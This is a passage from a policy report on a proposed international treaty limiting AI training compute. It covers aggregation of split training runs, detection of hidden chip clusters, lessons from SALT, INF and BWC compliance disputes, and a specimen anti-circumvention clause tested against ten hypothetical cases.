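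In April, MIRI reported that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's full paper, published in May, gives about the same figure for sites but puts the extra cost at roughly 50 percent for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The lower estimate is safer to use because it applies to a stated model size. Both estimates come from a simulator that Rahman fitted to experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and no more than 16 copies training at once, so the results for larger models are extrapolations. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of what the draft would ban.

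An extra 50 percent would not deter a government that badly wanted the model. The additional sites probably matter more, because each one needs equipment, premises and technicians, and any technician might report it.

Rahman expects the limit to be a small burden on everyone else, since ordinary research workstations and single eight-chip H100 servers are well below it. The burden may not stay small, because 16 of Nvidia's H200s are no faster than 16 H100s but have 2,256 gigabytes of memory, so a laboratory that replaced its 16 H100s with H200s would have to register. If the memory limit proves too weak, governments could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), but tracking chips would become harder and more intrusive. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit, but they chose 16 partly because smaller clusters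 are difficult to find.

### Adding up by model, control or plan

European Union law adds up the computation used to train each model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 explain what counts towards the total. They treat later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's life, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes an exception for a new large pre-training run, which creates a new model. For a distilled model, the total includes the computation that went into the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for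 general purpose AI models* (2025). The company's 120 runs would almost certainly count together under these rules.

The guidelines are more lenient towards those who modify another provider's model. Someone who does this becomes the provider of a new model only by using more than a third of the original's training computation, and then has duties only for the modification, as Orrick explains. This protects most researchers, but a fraction is a poor basis for a ban. A third of DeepSeek-R1's training is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the treaty's ceiling. Or suppose that 120 firms each do one run of the same size and pass the weights along. If each compares its run with the model it receives, none from the fourth firm onwards adds more than a third. The EU can tolerate such gaps more easily because crossing its threshold brings duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting incidents,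 rather than a prohibition.

American law on cash deposits considers who controls the transactions and whether they are part of a plan to avoid reporting. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and must add together smaller ones on the same day if they know that the same person is behind them. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is also a crime, whether done alone or with others, over any number of days and banks. Lawyers call this structuring. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for the same practice in AI, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) applies it to a developer who divides a run among several cloud companies.

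A cloud company sees only the part of a training run that it hosts, just as a bank sees only the deposits made with it. Kryś and colleagues expect split training to be difficult to detect unless providers share information, which they may be reluctant to do because they compete. The treaty could require the customer, who knows the total compute used, to declare it to every provider.

Deposit law also shows that a suspicious pattern can have an innocent explanation. In 2013 the US tax authorities seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a restaurant in Iowa and had kept her deposits below $10,000. She said she did this to save the bank paperwork. The government dropped the case, and in 2014 the tax authorities largely stopped such seizures when the money came from a legal source. Similarly, a laboratory that keeps every run at 9 × 10^21 FLOP may be training 120 different small models,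 which the ceiling was not meant to prevent.

Each way of adding up compute can also catch researchers with no connection to one another. Suppose a developer in A gets approval to train a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, then trains and publishes it. Then 300 research groups each fine-tune a copy with 10^21 FLOP.

| What the rule adds up | How it catches the 300 groups | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
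| All training of the same model | Their versions count as one model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | Count only the training that led to a particular set of weights, here 8.01 × 10^23 |
| All training under common control | The groups work at public universities, so A's government controls them all | Require the power to choose the size and design of the runs |
| All training under a common plan | The groups enter a public competition to improve the model | Require a plan to produce one model together |

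The repaired version of adding up by model is the best way to calculate the total. It treats successive runs, linked sites and different owners alike, because it follows the weights regardless of who did the training. Control and plan are more useful for deciding whom to hold responsible once the total exceeds the threshold.

The rule can still surprise an honest researcher at the end of a long chain. If the groups improved one another's versions in turn, the 201st group's run of only 10^21 would take the total past 10^24. The treaty should stop that run, since the model would have had that much training, but the group might not know the model's history. Drafters could require everyone who publishes weights to publish the running total with them, and protect anyone who relies on a published total in good faith.

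### When inspectors cannot find the pieces

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from misuse, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. It concludes that finding hidden chips is the first to become unworkable as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. Sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, largely because their cooling equipment is visible from space, but much smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings. The paper acknowledges that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

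In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (November 2026), Parshall is more hopeful about searches inside a country where inspectors can trust the electricity data. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. A site of that size would almost always stand out if it had its own meter. If it shared a meter with a much larger customer, it would not stand out, and inspectors would have to visit possible locations to find it.

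The number of random inspections needed depends on the size of the forbidden run. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 sites with 16 chips each. Around 2,600 inspections a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them within two years. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 sites, and detecting it would take about 24,000 inspections a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency makes. By the same method, a run at the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would need two sites, and detecting it would take about 90,000 inspections a year. A lower ceiling is therefore harder to enforce by random inspection, because a violation can involve fewer sites.

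B could not make those visits itself, because the MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any party's territory. A's own officials would have to do nearly all the searching, and B would have to trust both them and A's electricity data. The treaty should therefore require A to do things that B can check without finding a hidden site, such as keeping sales records for chips, auditing large buyers and protecting whistleblowers.

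The aggregation sentence becomes useful once someone finds a site. Inspectors who discover 16 H100s and a finished run of 9 × 10^21 FLOP would otherwise have found nothing unlawful, but the sentence lets them ask where the run's starting weights came from and how much training those weights had already had. The treaty should require developers to keep a record of both, even for runs too small to report, and treat a refusal to produce it as a breach.

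## Complaints, evidence and the risk of endless accusations

If A refuses to hand over a training record, B will probably accuse it of hiding a forbidden run, and A may accuse B of seeking commercial secrets. Some people blame broad treaty wording when these disputes drag on. Others think distrust and weak procedures produce accusations however the treaty is worded.

### Wording or distrust

The argument against broad wording is that it makes accusations easy to bring and hard to answer. If a treaty bans circumvention "in any other manner", one party could object to a loan, a research visit or a chip sale, and the other would struggle to prove that it had complied, because the treaty doesn't define what counts as circumvention.

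Both sides in a dispute over compliance might be sincere. The first SALT agreement on offensive weapons barred converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Soviet Union then replaced the SS-11, a light missile of about 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, of about 100, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). The agreed text limited only the silos, whose dimensions could grow by 10 to 15 percent. Increasing both depth and diameter by 15 percent would increase a silo's volume by 52 percent, and the SS-19 was only about 45 percent larger than the SS-11. Moscow could claim that it had kept to the text, but American critics felt cheated.

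The argument for blaming distrust is that a suspicious government can always find a rule to invoke, even a precise one. Broad wording may even help, by letting B ask questions early. Sidney Graybeal had represented the United States on the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two superpowers discussed compliance. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), he told senators that exact limits can encourage the other side to design around them, and that general language often makes suspicious conduct easier to challenge. But he also considered agreed definitions essential.

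### Fourteen questions in Geneva

The commission met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. By July 1979 the United States had raised eight questions about compliance and the Soviet Union six, according to a State Department report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed. Half of them show the range:

| Question | What was in doubt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New silos at Soviet missile fields, seen in 1973 | Whether they were launchers or control centres | The US accepted in early 1977 that they were control centres |
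| The SS-19 missile, raised in 1975 | The meaning of "heavy" | The SALT II negotiators agreed on a definition |
| A Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to track missiles in 1973 and 1974 | The meaning of "tested in an ABM mode" | The Soviet side denied a breach, but the activity soon stopped |
| A new radar on Kamchatka, seen in October 1975 | Which test ranges already existed in 1972 | The Soviet side confirmed its two ranges, and both sides clarified the rule for new ones |
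| 41 old Soviet launchers not dismantled on time, 1976 | Nothing, since the Soviet side admitted the delay | The Soviet side finished by 1 June 1976 and held back new submarines until then |
| American shelters over missile silos, used from 1973 | Whether they were "deliberate concealment" | The US nearly halved their size in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979 |
| New American early-warning radars, raised in October 1978 | Whether they could support a national missile defence | The US supplied technical details, and the Soviet side took note |

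By a rough count, six of the fourteen questions depended on the meaning of an undefined phrase, which in three cases was "deliberate concealment". Seven were about facts, such as what a radar was for or whether a site had really closed. The last was a Soviet complaint about leaks to the press. Three of the disputes about wording, over the SS-19, the American shelters and a net covering a Soviet test silo, also came up in the SALT II talks, where negotiators defined "heavy" and agreed to ban silo shelters that impede verification. All the disputes about wording except the one over the SS-19 ended, or at least subsided, when one side changed its conduct or both clarified the rule.

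The State Department had a motive to present the commission as a success, because the Senate was then considering SALT II. The commission's critics pointed out that a settlement could come too late. The Heritage Foundation reported that the Soviet Union had run more than a dozen radar tests before the United States formally objected, enough to collect the data it wanted. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a 1978 press report, summarised the administration's finding that Moscow had fully exploited the loopholes but committed no clear-cut violation.

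The commission achieved much less in the 1980s. The Reagan administration played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985 while public allegations of cheating multiplied, according to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*. In January 1984 the administration announced that the Soviet Union was violating several agreements, had "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty and had "probably" violated two further SALT II provisions (Reagan Library, 1984). When a new list of nine allegations followed in December 1985, the Soviet news agency Tass dismissed it as an "anti-Soviet song and dance" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*).

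The ABM Treaty's wording had barely changed since the 1970s, which suggests that politics caused much of the deterioration. But Soviet conduct had also changed. The radar near Krasnoyarsk broke a specific rule, and no procedure could have resolved that accusation while the radar stood.

The charges about coded missile-test signals are better evidence against broad wording. Graybeal had approved of leaving "deliberate concealment" undefined, partly because a precise rule would have revealed which signals American intelligence needed. SALT II banned coding that impeded verification but did not list the signals. By 1984 the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of violating that provision. The broad wording had given the United States grounds to complain, as Graybeal expected, but it did not help the two governments agree on which signals the Soviet Union had to leave uncoded.

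### Laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia alleged that the United States was running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. B might make a similar complaint, accusing A of sponsoring forbidden work and H of hosting it. But the United States and Ukraine both belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, whereas H has not joined the AI treaty.

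Russia first used the Convention's consultation procedure. Eighty-nine states met in Geneva from 5 to 9 September 2022 and reached no consensus. On 24 October Russia made the first complaint to the Security Council in the Convention's history, under Article VI. It proposed that all fifteen Council members form a commission and report by 30 November. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022) records that only Russia and China voted in favour on 2 November. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

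Most of the states that explained their votes thought Russia lacked evidence for its accusation. Norway found no "probable cause" for an investigation, and Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case", meaning enough evidence to need an answer. China replied that the United States and Ukraine had left some of Russia's questions unanswered. The Convention's wording leaves some room for interpretation, because it allows biological agents in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification without listing them. But the accusation did not fail for that reason, since a programme to make weapons from plague or anthrax would be illegal on any reading.

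The procedure was weak as well. According to Security Council Report (2022), some Council members had wanted the draft to specify the commission's mandate and working methods because it would set a precedent. Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused, would both have sat on the commission. The United States could also have vetoed the resolution if it had attracted enough votes to pass. Missing evidence and wartime politics therefore explain the outcome better than vague text does. But the Convention has no inspectors who could have cleared the United States and Ukraine, so Russia could keep repeating the charge. The United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001.

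### Mutual charges under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty clearly banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile in that range. Russia denied it and asked for proof. American officials did not publicly identify the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, and did not describe the alleged method until November 2018. They said Russia had tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher and over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher, to make it look legal.

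Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed the missile's launcher and container to journalists and foreign officers, but this could not establish how far the missile could fly. The treaty's inspections had ended in May 2001, and its consultative commission met only twice during the dispute, in 2016 and 2017. NATO governments backed the American finding in December 2018. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

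Russia made its own accusations, including one about a US missile-defence system in Romania, an American ally. The system's launchers were derived from the Mk 41, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. Washington replied that the land version lacked the equipment to fire Tomahawks and had never done so. Sixteen days after leaving the treaty, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a Mk 41 in California.

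This second dispute did involve wording. Under the treaty, testing one launcher with a banned missile affected every launcher "of that type", and the two governments disagreed about what made two launchers the same type. Russia's practical worry was that there might be Tomahawks in Romania, and an inspection could still have checked that. In January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States offered to discuss a way to confirm that there were none, in exchange for similar access in Russia.

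The text was clear on the missile itself, but the dispute remained unresolved because the United States withheld evidence, no inspectors could visit and neither government would concede.

The three records together suggest that loose wording increases the number of complaints, while evidence, procedure and politics largely determine whether they end. This inference is indirect, because none of the records includes a test of a general clause like Article XII of SALT II. The WTO's experience supports the inference, because judges there could settle what an open phrase meant. A and B could probably tolerate a general clause if they had a reliable way to establish facts.

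### The complaints procedure in the MIRI draft

Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that suspects another of a violation notifies it, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The accused must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the article, allows ten days for the explanation. If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council to help adjudicate. The council may then order extra monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions, which can include force.

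Article X lets a party request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the team.

If B complained on the first day of a run on 4,000 H100s and the council acted as soon as it had A's explanation, these deadlines would allow inspectors to arrive on day six, about when the run reached the ceiling. But neither article gives the council a deadline.

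The council's two founding members, the United States and China, must both agree, so either can block an inspection or a finding against itself or an ally. MIRI describes the council as a possible neutral arbitrator, but it could be neutral only in disputes where neither founder had a stake.

The United Nations Charter partly addresses this problem. Article 27 requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, though members have mostly ignored the rule for decades. The same rule would not help a council of two, because the accuser would decide alone if only the accused abstained, and no one could vote if both did.

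The limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any party's territory protects the accused from harassment. One accuser could use up the whole allowance, so drafters should reserve some inspections for other parties.

The inspections do not extend to H, because H never agreed to admit anyone. The council can only ask H for information. B might learn more from the company's offices in A, which should have contracts and login records, but it is unclear whether an office without chips counts as a "suspected site". The drafters should state that it does.

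### Force on "credible evidence"

Article XII lets a single party take protective actions if there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of specified articles. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Parties should try sanctions and other measures first, except in an emergency. The council reviews the action afterwards, but if the state that carried it out is a council member, it can block any criticism.

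Article XII does not require a party to finish the complaints procedure before acting, although Scher and colleagues hope that the deadlines are short enough for parties to wait. The test for a challenge inspection, "credible information", is almost the same as the test for an attack. B could bomb a data centre in A without anyone's consent, but would need A's consent to inspect it if both sat on the council.

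A vague anti-circumvention clause would make this more dangerous. Suppose the drafters add one to Article IV, which contains the training limits. A's company then buys a model from H, and B calls the purchase circumvention. Article II presumes that such violations are aimed at superintelligence, so B could argue that a commercial contract justified an attack. A would have good replies, including that any action has to be necessary and proportionate, but B might act before hearing them.

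Drafters could prevent this by putting the anti-circumvention clause in a new article that Article XII does not mention. A breach would then lead to talks, inspections and sanctions, and force would be an issue only if B had separate evidence of an attempt to build a superintelligence. They could add protection by limiting the presumption in Article II to runs that inspectors had measured above the ceiling.

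An agreement between A and B cannot authorise an attack on H, which is not a party to it, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence, but many governments would dispute that a training run is an actual or imminent armed attack.

### Talking first and pausing the run

A duty to consult before publicly accusing A would let A correct a mistake without losing face. The Geneva commission kept its proceedings private, and both Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, said this allowed frank exchanges. The Soviet side objected when articles about alleged violations appeared before a special session in early 1975.

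Secrecy also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether officials have settled a problem or ignored it. Graybeal suggested keeping the talks private and reconsidering afterwards whether to publish the results. An AI treaty could set a private period of ten days, after which the parties would publish at least the question and the outcome.

Ten days is a long time to let a suspected run continue, so the treaty could require A's company to pause it and preserve its records while the governments talk. At the earlier estimate of about $86,000 a day in lost value for 4,000 H100s, a ten-day pause would cost the company roughly $860,000. That is tolerable once, but B could damage a competitor by demanding pauses repeatedly, so B should have to cover the cost of any pause it requests without a reasonable basis.

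### How much proof, and from whom

The American charges of 1984 used several degrees of certainty without a common standard for when a suspicion became a violation. In 2022 members of the Security Council applied different tests to the same Russian documents. An AI treaty could tie the required proof to the consequence:

| Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Asking A for an explanation | A specific reason for concern, such as a named data centre |
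| A pause or an inspection | Evidence from a source other than B's own assertion that a violation may be under way |
| A finding against A | Circumvention is more likely than not |
| Severe sanctions | Clear and convincing evidence |

The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges, as it did in Bosnia's case against Serbia. That standard would be too strict for an ordinary complaint about a training run, because the accused state controls most of the evidence.

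The court dealt with that difficulty in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. It held that Albania's control of its waters by itself neither proved that Albania knew about the mines nor shifted the burden of proof. But because that control made direct proof hard to obtain, Britain could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. An AI treaty could go further and require A to explain suspicious facts. If A withheld its company's contracts without a good reason, the people judging the case could assume that the contracts supported B.

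B might abuse this duty to obtain secrets. Graybeal warned against letting the Soviet Union use the commission to collect intelligence. B should therefore be able to request only the records of a named run, and a neutral examiner could read the sensitive ones. The examiner could also review B's intelligence. That might have helped in the INF dispute, where Washington feared exposing its sources.

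Someone other than the two governments would have to weigh the complaints and evidence. Each government could nominate two experts from a list agreed in advance, and they could draw a fifth by lot. The United States and China probably would not let such a panel impose sanctions, but they might accept a published finding on narrow questions, such as how many FLOP a training run used and who chose its size. The accused government could still block a penalty, but it could not block the finding.

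### Advance rulings for companies

Many disputes would never start if companies could ask beforehand whether a transaction is allowed. Article VIII of the MIRI draft already directs the technical body to answer questions from researchers and organisations about the boundaries of restricted research. The same service could be extended to chip sales, foreign data centres and contracts for models.

The US Justice Department runs a similar scheme for the American law against bribing foreign officials. A company describes a planned transaction, and the department replies within 30 days of receiving a complete request. A favourable answer creates a presumption that the transaction is lawful, which prosecutors can rebut. Companies have used the scheme only about sixty times since 1980, perhaps because they have to disclose their plans to a prosecutor. A treaty body might also get few applications,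 especially if Chinese companies thought American officials would read them, or American companies thought Chinese officials would.

Advance advice can also preserve a loophole. The US Commerce Department's 2009 advice that its export rules did not cover cloud computing helped Chinese companies rent chips lawfully for years. Rulings should therefore last for a limited time, perhaps a year, and cover only the facts the company disclosed. The technical body should publish them without names, so that B can object before many companies rely on them.

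### Penalties for abusive complaints

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its Executive Council stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This requires the votes of three-quarters of all council members, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. If there has been abuse, the council considers whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

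Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, an inspection needs the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the state that made it for the preparations and suspend that state's rights to request inspections and to sit on the council.

There is little evidence on whether such penalties work. The test-ban treaty's rules have never applied, and no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although several have accused others of violating it. Governments may fear retaliation or an inspection that finds nothing. This record suggests drafters of an AI treaty should worry about honest states staying silent as well as false complaints.

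The chemical weapons rule is the better model for inspections inside A, because a visit goes ahead unless a large majority objects. Using that rule would require a council with many more than two members, or the panel of experts could decide instead. B should be penalized only if it knew its claim was false or repeated a rejected claim without new evidence. Even then, B should lose only the right to demand pauses and inspections, and only for a time. It should keep the right to ask questions.

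### Evidence of work done abroad

MIRI also expects a coalition that controls the chip supply to be able to detect dangerous development in countries that do not join. Supply records and satellites might well reveal a large data centre in H. To win a complaint against A, B would also have to connect the data centre to A:

| What B must show | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| H has enough chips | Sales records, satellite images, electricity use | Small sites are easy to hide |
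| The chips did a run above the ceiling | Operator's logs, saved copies of the model, on-chip records | H need not provide them, and older chips keep no such records |
| A's company directed or ordered the run | Contracts, payments, login records, training code | A can delay or conceal them |
| A's government knew | Export licences, B's written warnings, whistleblowers | Officials may have avoided writing anything down |

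Electricity use shows how heavily the chips were used but not what they computed. If 4,000 H100s ran for 23 days at half speed, they could have trained the company's model or answered questions from customers. One method in Article VII of the draft could distinguish between these uses. The operator declares what its chips did, and the technical body reruns some of that work to check that the results match. But in H this depends on the operator's cooperation, which A could secure only by making it a condition of supplying chips.

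Whistleblowers could provide evidence that the machines cannot, such as who gave the order. Article X protects employees, contractors and suppliers who report violations, voids secrecy agreements that would stop them from reporting, and requires parties to offer them asylum. H could still prosecute an engineer who reported a violation before leaving the country.

The same article encourages parties to help detect dangerous work in non-party states but does not require them to, so A could decline to investigate its ally. The treaty should at least require A to obtain and hand over what its own companies know about large runs abroad, and require those companies to keep contracts, login records and training logs for several years. B could then pursue its complaint even if H refused to answer any questions.

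## A combined specimen clause tested on ten cases

Even with good records from A's companies, B needs a rule whose violation it could prove from those records. The general clause, the list of named acts and the ban on conflicting obligations each leave gaps, so some drafters might prefer to combine all three.

### A specimen article

The article below is an illustration written for this report, and no government or institute has proposed it. It would be part of the treaty between A and B, in which "the limit" is 10^24 FLOP per training run. It assumes a technical body like the one in the MIRI draft.

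1. *Named acts.* No Party shall conduct, direct or order a training run above the limit in any country. No Party shall fund or host a training run, or supply AI chips for one, if it knows that the run may exceed the limit. No Party shall publish, or send to a non-party, unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, even if the training predates this treaty. Each Party shall forbid the same acts to its nationals and companies, wherever they act, and enforce the ban.
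2. *Other routes.* No Party shall circumvent the limit through any other State or entity or in any other manner, whether or not the route resembles an act named in paragraph 1. A Party circumvents the limit only if its conduct contributes substantially to a training run above the limit, and it either seeks that result or knows that the result may follow and accepts it.
3. *Adding up.* The FLOP of a training run include all FLOP previously used to train any weights from which the run starts or which it combines, regardless of who did that training, where or when. For further training of a model that predates this treaty, only FLOP added afterwards count, and the limit is 10^23 FLOP.
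4. *Proxies.* A Party is responsible for a training run abroad if one of its nationals or companies can choose the run's size and design, or has arranged in advance to receive the model, unless the Party took all reasonable measures to prevent the run. If one owner from a Party, or several acting together, hold half of a developer's shares or most of its board seats, the Party is responsible in the same way unless it shows that they have no say over training runs and no advance claim on the model.
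5. *Other commitments.* No Party shall assume an international obligation or undertaking that would help anyone exceed the limit. A Party may continue deliveries under an earlier agreement that the Annex lists, up to the capacity and until the date stated there. The Annex may list only agreements signed before the Parties announced their negotiations.
6. *Approved trade.* Despite paragraphs 1, 2 and 5, a Party may allow (a) sales of AI chips to one buyer of up to 16 H100-equivalents a year; (b) deliveries to a data centre that the technical body has approved, up to the approved capacity, and replacements for failed parts there; and (c) publication of weights with the technical body's approval. If the technical body warns in writing that a buyer or site is preparing a training run above the limit, this permission ends for later deliveries.
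7. *Consultation.* A Party that suspects a breach shall give the other its reasons privately before accusing it in public. The other Party shall answer within five days, have the suspected run paused for up to ten days and preserve the records. A breach of this article does not by itself justify the use of force.

Paragraph 2 combines an effect test with a purpose test, but B can prove purpose by showing that A knew of the risk and accepted it, as under EU sanctions.

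### How lawyers would read the article

If A and B disagreed about the meaning of a word, their lawyers would start from Article 31 of the Vienna Convention. It requires them to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes (Villiger, *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 2009). If the drafters stated in the preamble that the limit applies wherever a run takes place, A would find it harder to argue that paragraph 1 applies only within its own borders.

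Lawyers also have older rules of interpretation, many with Latin names. Pellet's *Canons of Interpretation under the Vienna Convention* compares them to a toolbox. An interpreter may pick the ones that help, but may not use them to overturn a reading that Article 31 of the Convention supports.

Under one of these rules, a list is closed, covering only what it names, unless its wording suggests otherwise. Paragraph 1 is a closed list. If it stood alone, A could argue that the parties meant to allow everything else, such as giving a developer in H a large collection of training data. Paragraph 2 defeats that argument by expressly forbidding other routes.

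General words after a list usually cover only things of the same kind. A park rule against "cars, motorcycles and other vehicles" probably doesn't cover prams. A WTO panel reasoned similarly in *Russia* (2019), a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. WTO rules allow a member to protect its essential security interests in time of "war or other emergency in international relations", and the same provision covers nuclear materials and the arms trade. The panel concluded from this context that an emergency must involve defence, military or public-order interests, so a political or economic quarrel is not enough. Russia still won because its conflict with Ukraine qualified.

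A could use the same reasoning to narrow "in any other manner". Paragraph 1 mostly covers money, premises, chips and weights, so A could argue that training data or advice is a different kind of help. The words "whether or not the route resembles an act named in paragraph 1" are meant to prevent this.

The MIRI draft allows such an argument. Scher and colleagues would forbid parties to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" so that a cluster no longer counts as covered. Suppose a state university sells 10 of its 24 H100s to pay for repairs. On its own, "otherwise reassign" seems to cover the sale, but next to "conceal" it could be read as covering only moves intended to hide the cluster.

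Paragraph 6 permits some deliveries that paragraph 2 might forbid. Lawyers often let the more specific provision prevail over the general one, but as Pellet notes, the International Law Commission concluded that this depends on the context. Paragraph 6 therefore opens with "Despite paragraphs 1, 2 and 5", so that it prevails over them.

Neither side could rely on a general rule of interpretation that favours its reading. B might argue that exceptions such as paragraph 6 must always be read narrowly, but the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that as an automatic rule in 1998. A might argue that any doubt favours a state's freedom to act, but in 1929 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, accepted that argument only where the parties' intention remains doubtful after everything else has been considered.

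The parties' conduct after signing can also affect the clause's meaning, but under Article 31 it must show that they agree on that meaning. The WTO panel surveyed how governments had used the security exception since the 1940s and found no common understanding. B's silence about a few chip sales to H would therefore prove little. A should get any agreed reading in writing.

### What "including but not limited to" would change

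Suppose the drafters rewrote part of paragraph 1 to bar every party from assisting a run above the limit, "including but not limited to" funding it, hosting it or supplying chips. An insurer owned by A's government then covers a data centre in H against fire, knowing that a developer plans a forbidden run there.

Insurance is not a named act in the specimen, so B would have to rely on paragraph 2. The developer could train the model without fire insurance, so the policy is not a substantial contribution and B would probably lose. Under the rewritten paragraph, B would need to show only that insurance is a form of assistance. A would reply that insurance, unlike money, premises and chips, is not essential to the training run. With the five extra words, either side could win a case that A would probably win under the original paragraph.

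They would also make paragraph 1 a second general clause, without the safeguards in paragraph 2. In paragraph 6 they would help A instead, because A could claim that some unlisted kind of trade was approved too. The specimen leaves them out of paragraphs 1 and 6.

The phrase "including, but not limited to" does not guarantee a broad reading. The 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism defines "funds" as "assets of every kind" and uses the phrase to introduce financial examples. Ukraine asked the International Court of Justice (2024) for an order stopping Russian officials from providing "weapons or other funds" to armed groups in Ukraine. The court considered the definition's context, purpose and drafting history, and held that funds are resources provided for their monetary value, which excludes weapons and training camps.

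Marusiak (2024), in *Narrow interpretation of the term funds*, defends the result, arguing that the convention deals with paying for terrorism, not terrorism in general. Three judges read the same words broadly. Judge Bhandari took "assets of every kind" literally, and Judge Pocar objected that the majority had in effect changed the phrase to "assets of some kind".

The MIRI draft uses both forms. Its definitions of AI chips and chip-making equipment contain "including but not limited to", while its ban on assisting research has only "including". Most lawyers would treat all these lists as open. But A could argue that drafters who used the longer phrase in one article meant something narrower when they wrote only "including" in another. A single definition of "including" would settle this.

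### Ten cases

In the table, "the run" is the company's training run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. When a company or investor breaks the rule, A is in breach if it failed to forbid the act or enforce the ban.

| Case | Result | Deciding paragraph | Where honest readers could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud rental: a software company in A rents 200 H100s in H to use a finished model | Allowed | 1 | Whether its rent "funds" another customer's forbidden run in the same building |
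| Run moved to H: A's company rents 4,000 H100s there and directs the run from home | A is responsible, unless it took all reasonable measures | 4 | Who chose the size, if local staff extended a smaller run |
| Subsidiary: A's company owns 49 percent of a firm in H and appoints most directors, and the firm does the run | A is responsible, unless it took all reasonable measures or rebuts the presumption | 4 | Whether the directors take instructions from A's company |
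| Funded start-up: an investor in A pays for a start-up in H to do the run | Forbidden if the investor knew the run might exceed the limit | 1 | Whether a business plan that mentions a "frontier model" proves knowledge |
| Independent start-up: eleven pension funds in A own 55 percent, but the founders in H decide on the run | A is not responsible | 4 | Whether funds that follow the same voting adviser are "acting together" |
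| Chip sale to a non-party: an exporter sells 4,000 H100s to a cloud company in H, which rents them out for the run two years later | Allowed, unless the exporter knew of the risk | 1 | Whether an order far larger than the buyer's business needed proves knowledge |
| Spare parts: a supplier sends 30 chips to an approved data centre in H to replace failed ones | Allowed | 6 | Whether a chip twice as fast is a replacement or extra capacity |
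| Open release: A's company publishes the private weights of a 2025 model trained with 10^26 FLOP | Forbidden without the technical body's approval | 1 | Whether a much smaller model derived from those weights is still the same model |
| Split runs: a company in A trains one model in 120 runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP | Forbidden from the 112th run | 3 | Whether a new model trained on the old one's answers continues the total |
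| Earlier hosting deal: A supplies a data centre in H under an agreement that predates the talks | Allowed if the Annex lists it, up to the stated capacity and date | 5 | Whether a building added later belongs to the listed site |

None of the tools would work as well alone. If the clause had only paragraph 2, B would have to prove a substantial contribution and knowledge even when A's company directed the run. Paragraph 5 by itself would matter only for the hosting deal. Paragraph 1 covers the moved run and the investor's payment, but without the adding-up rule it would not cover the 120 runs.

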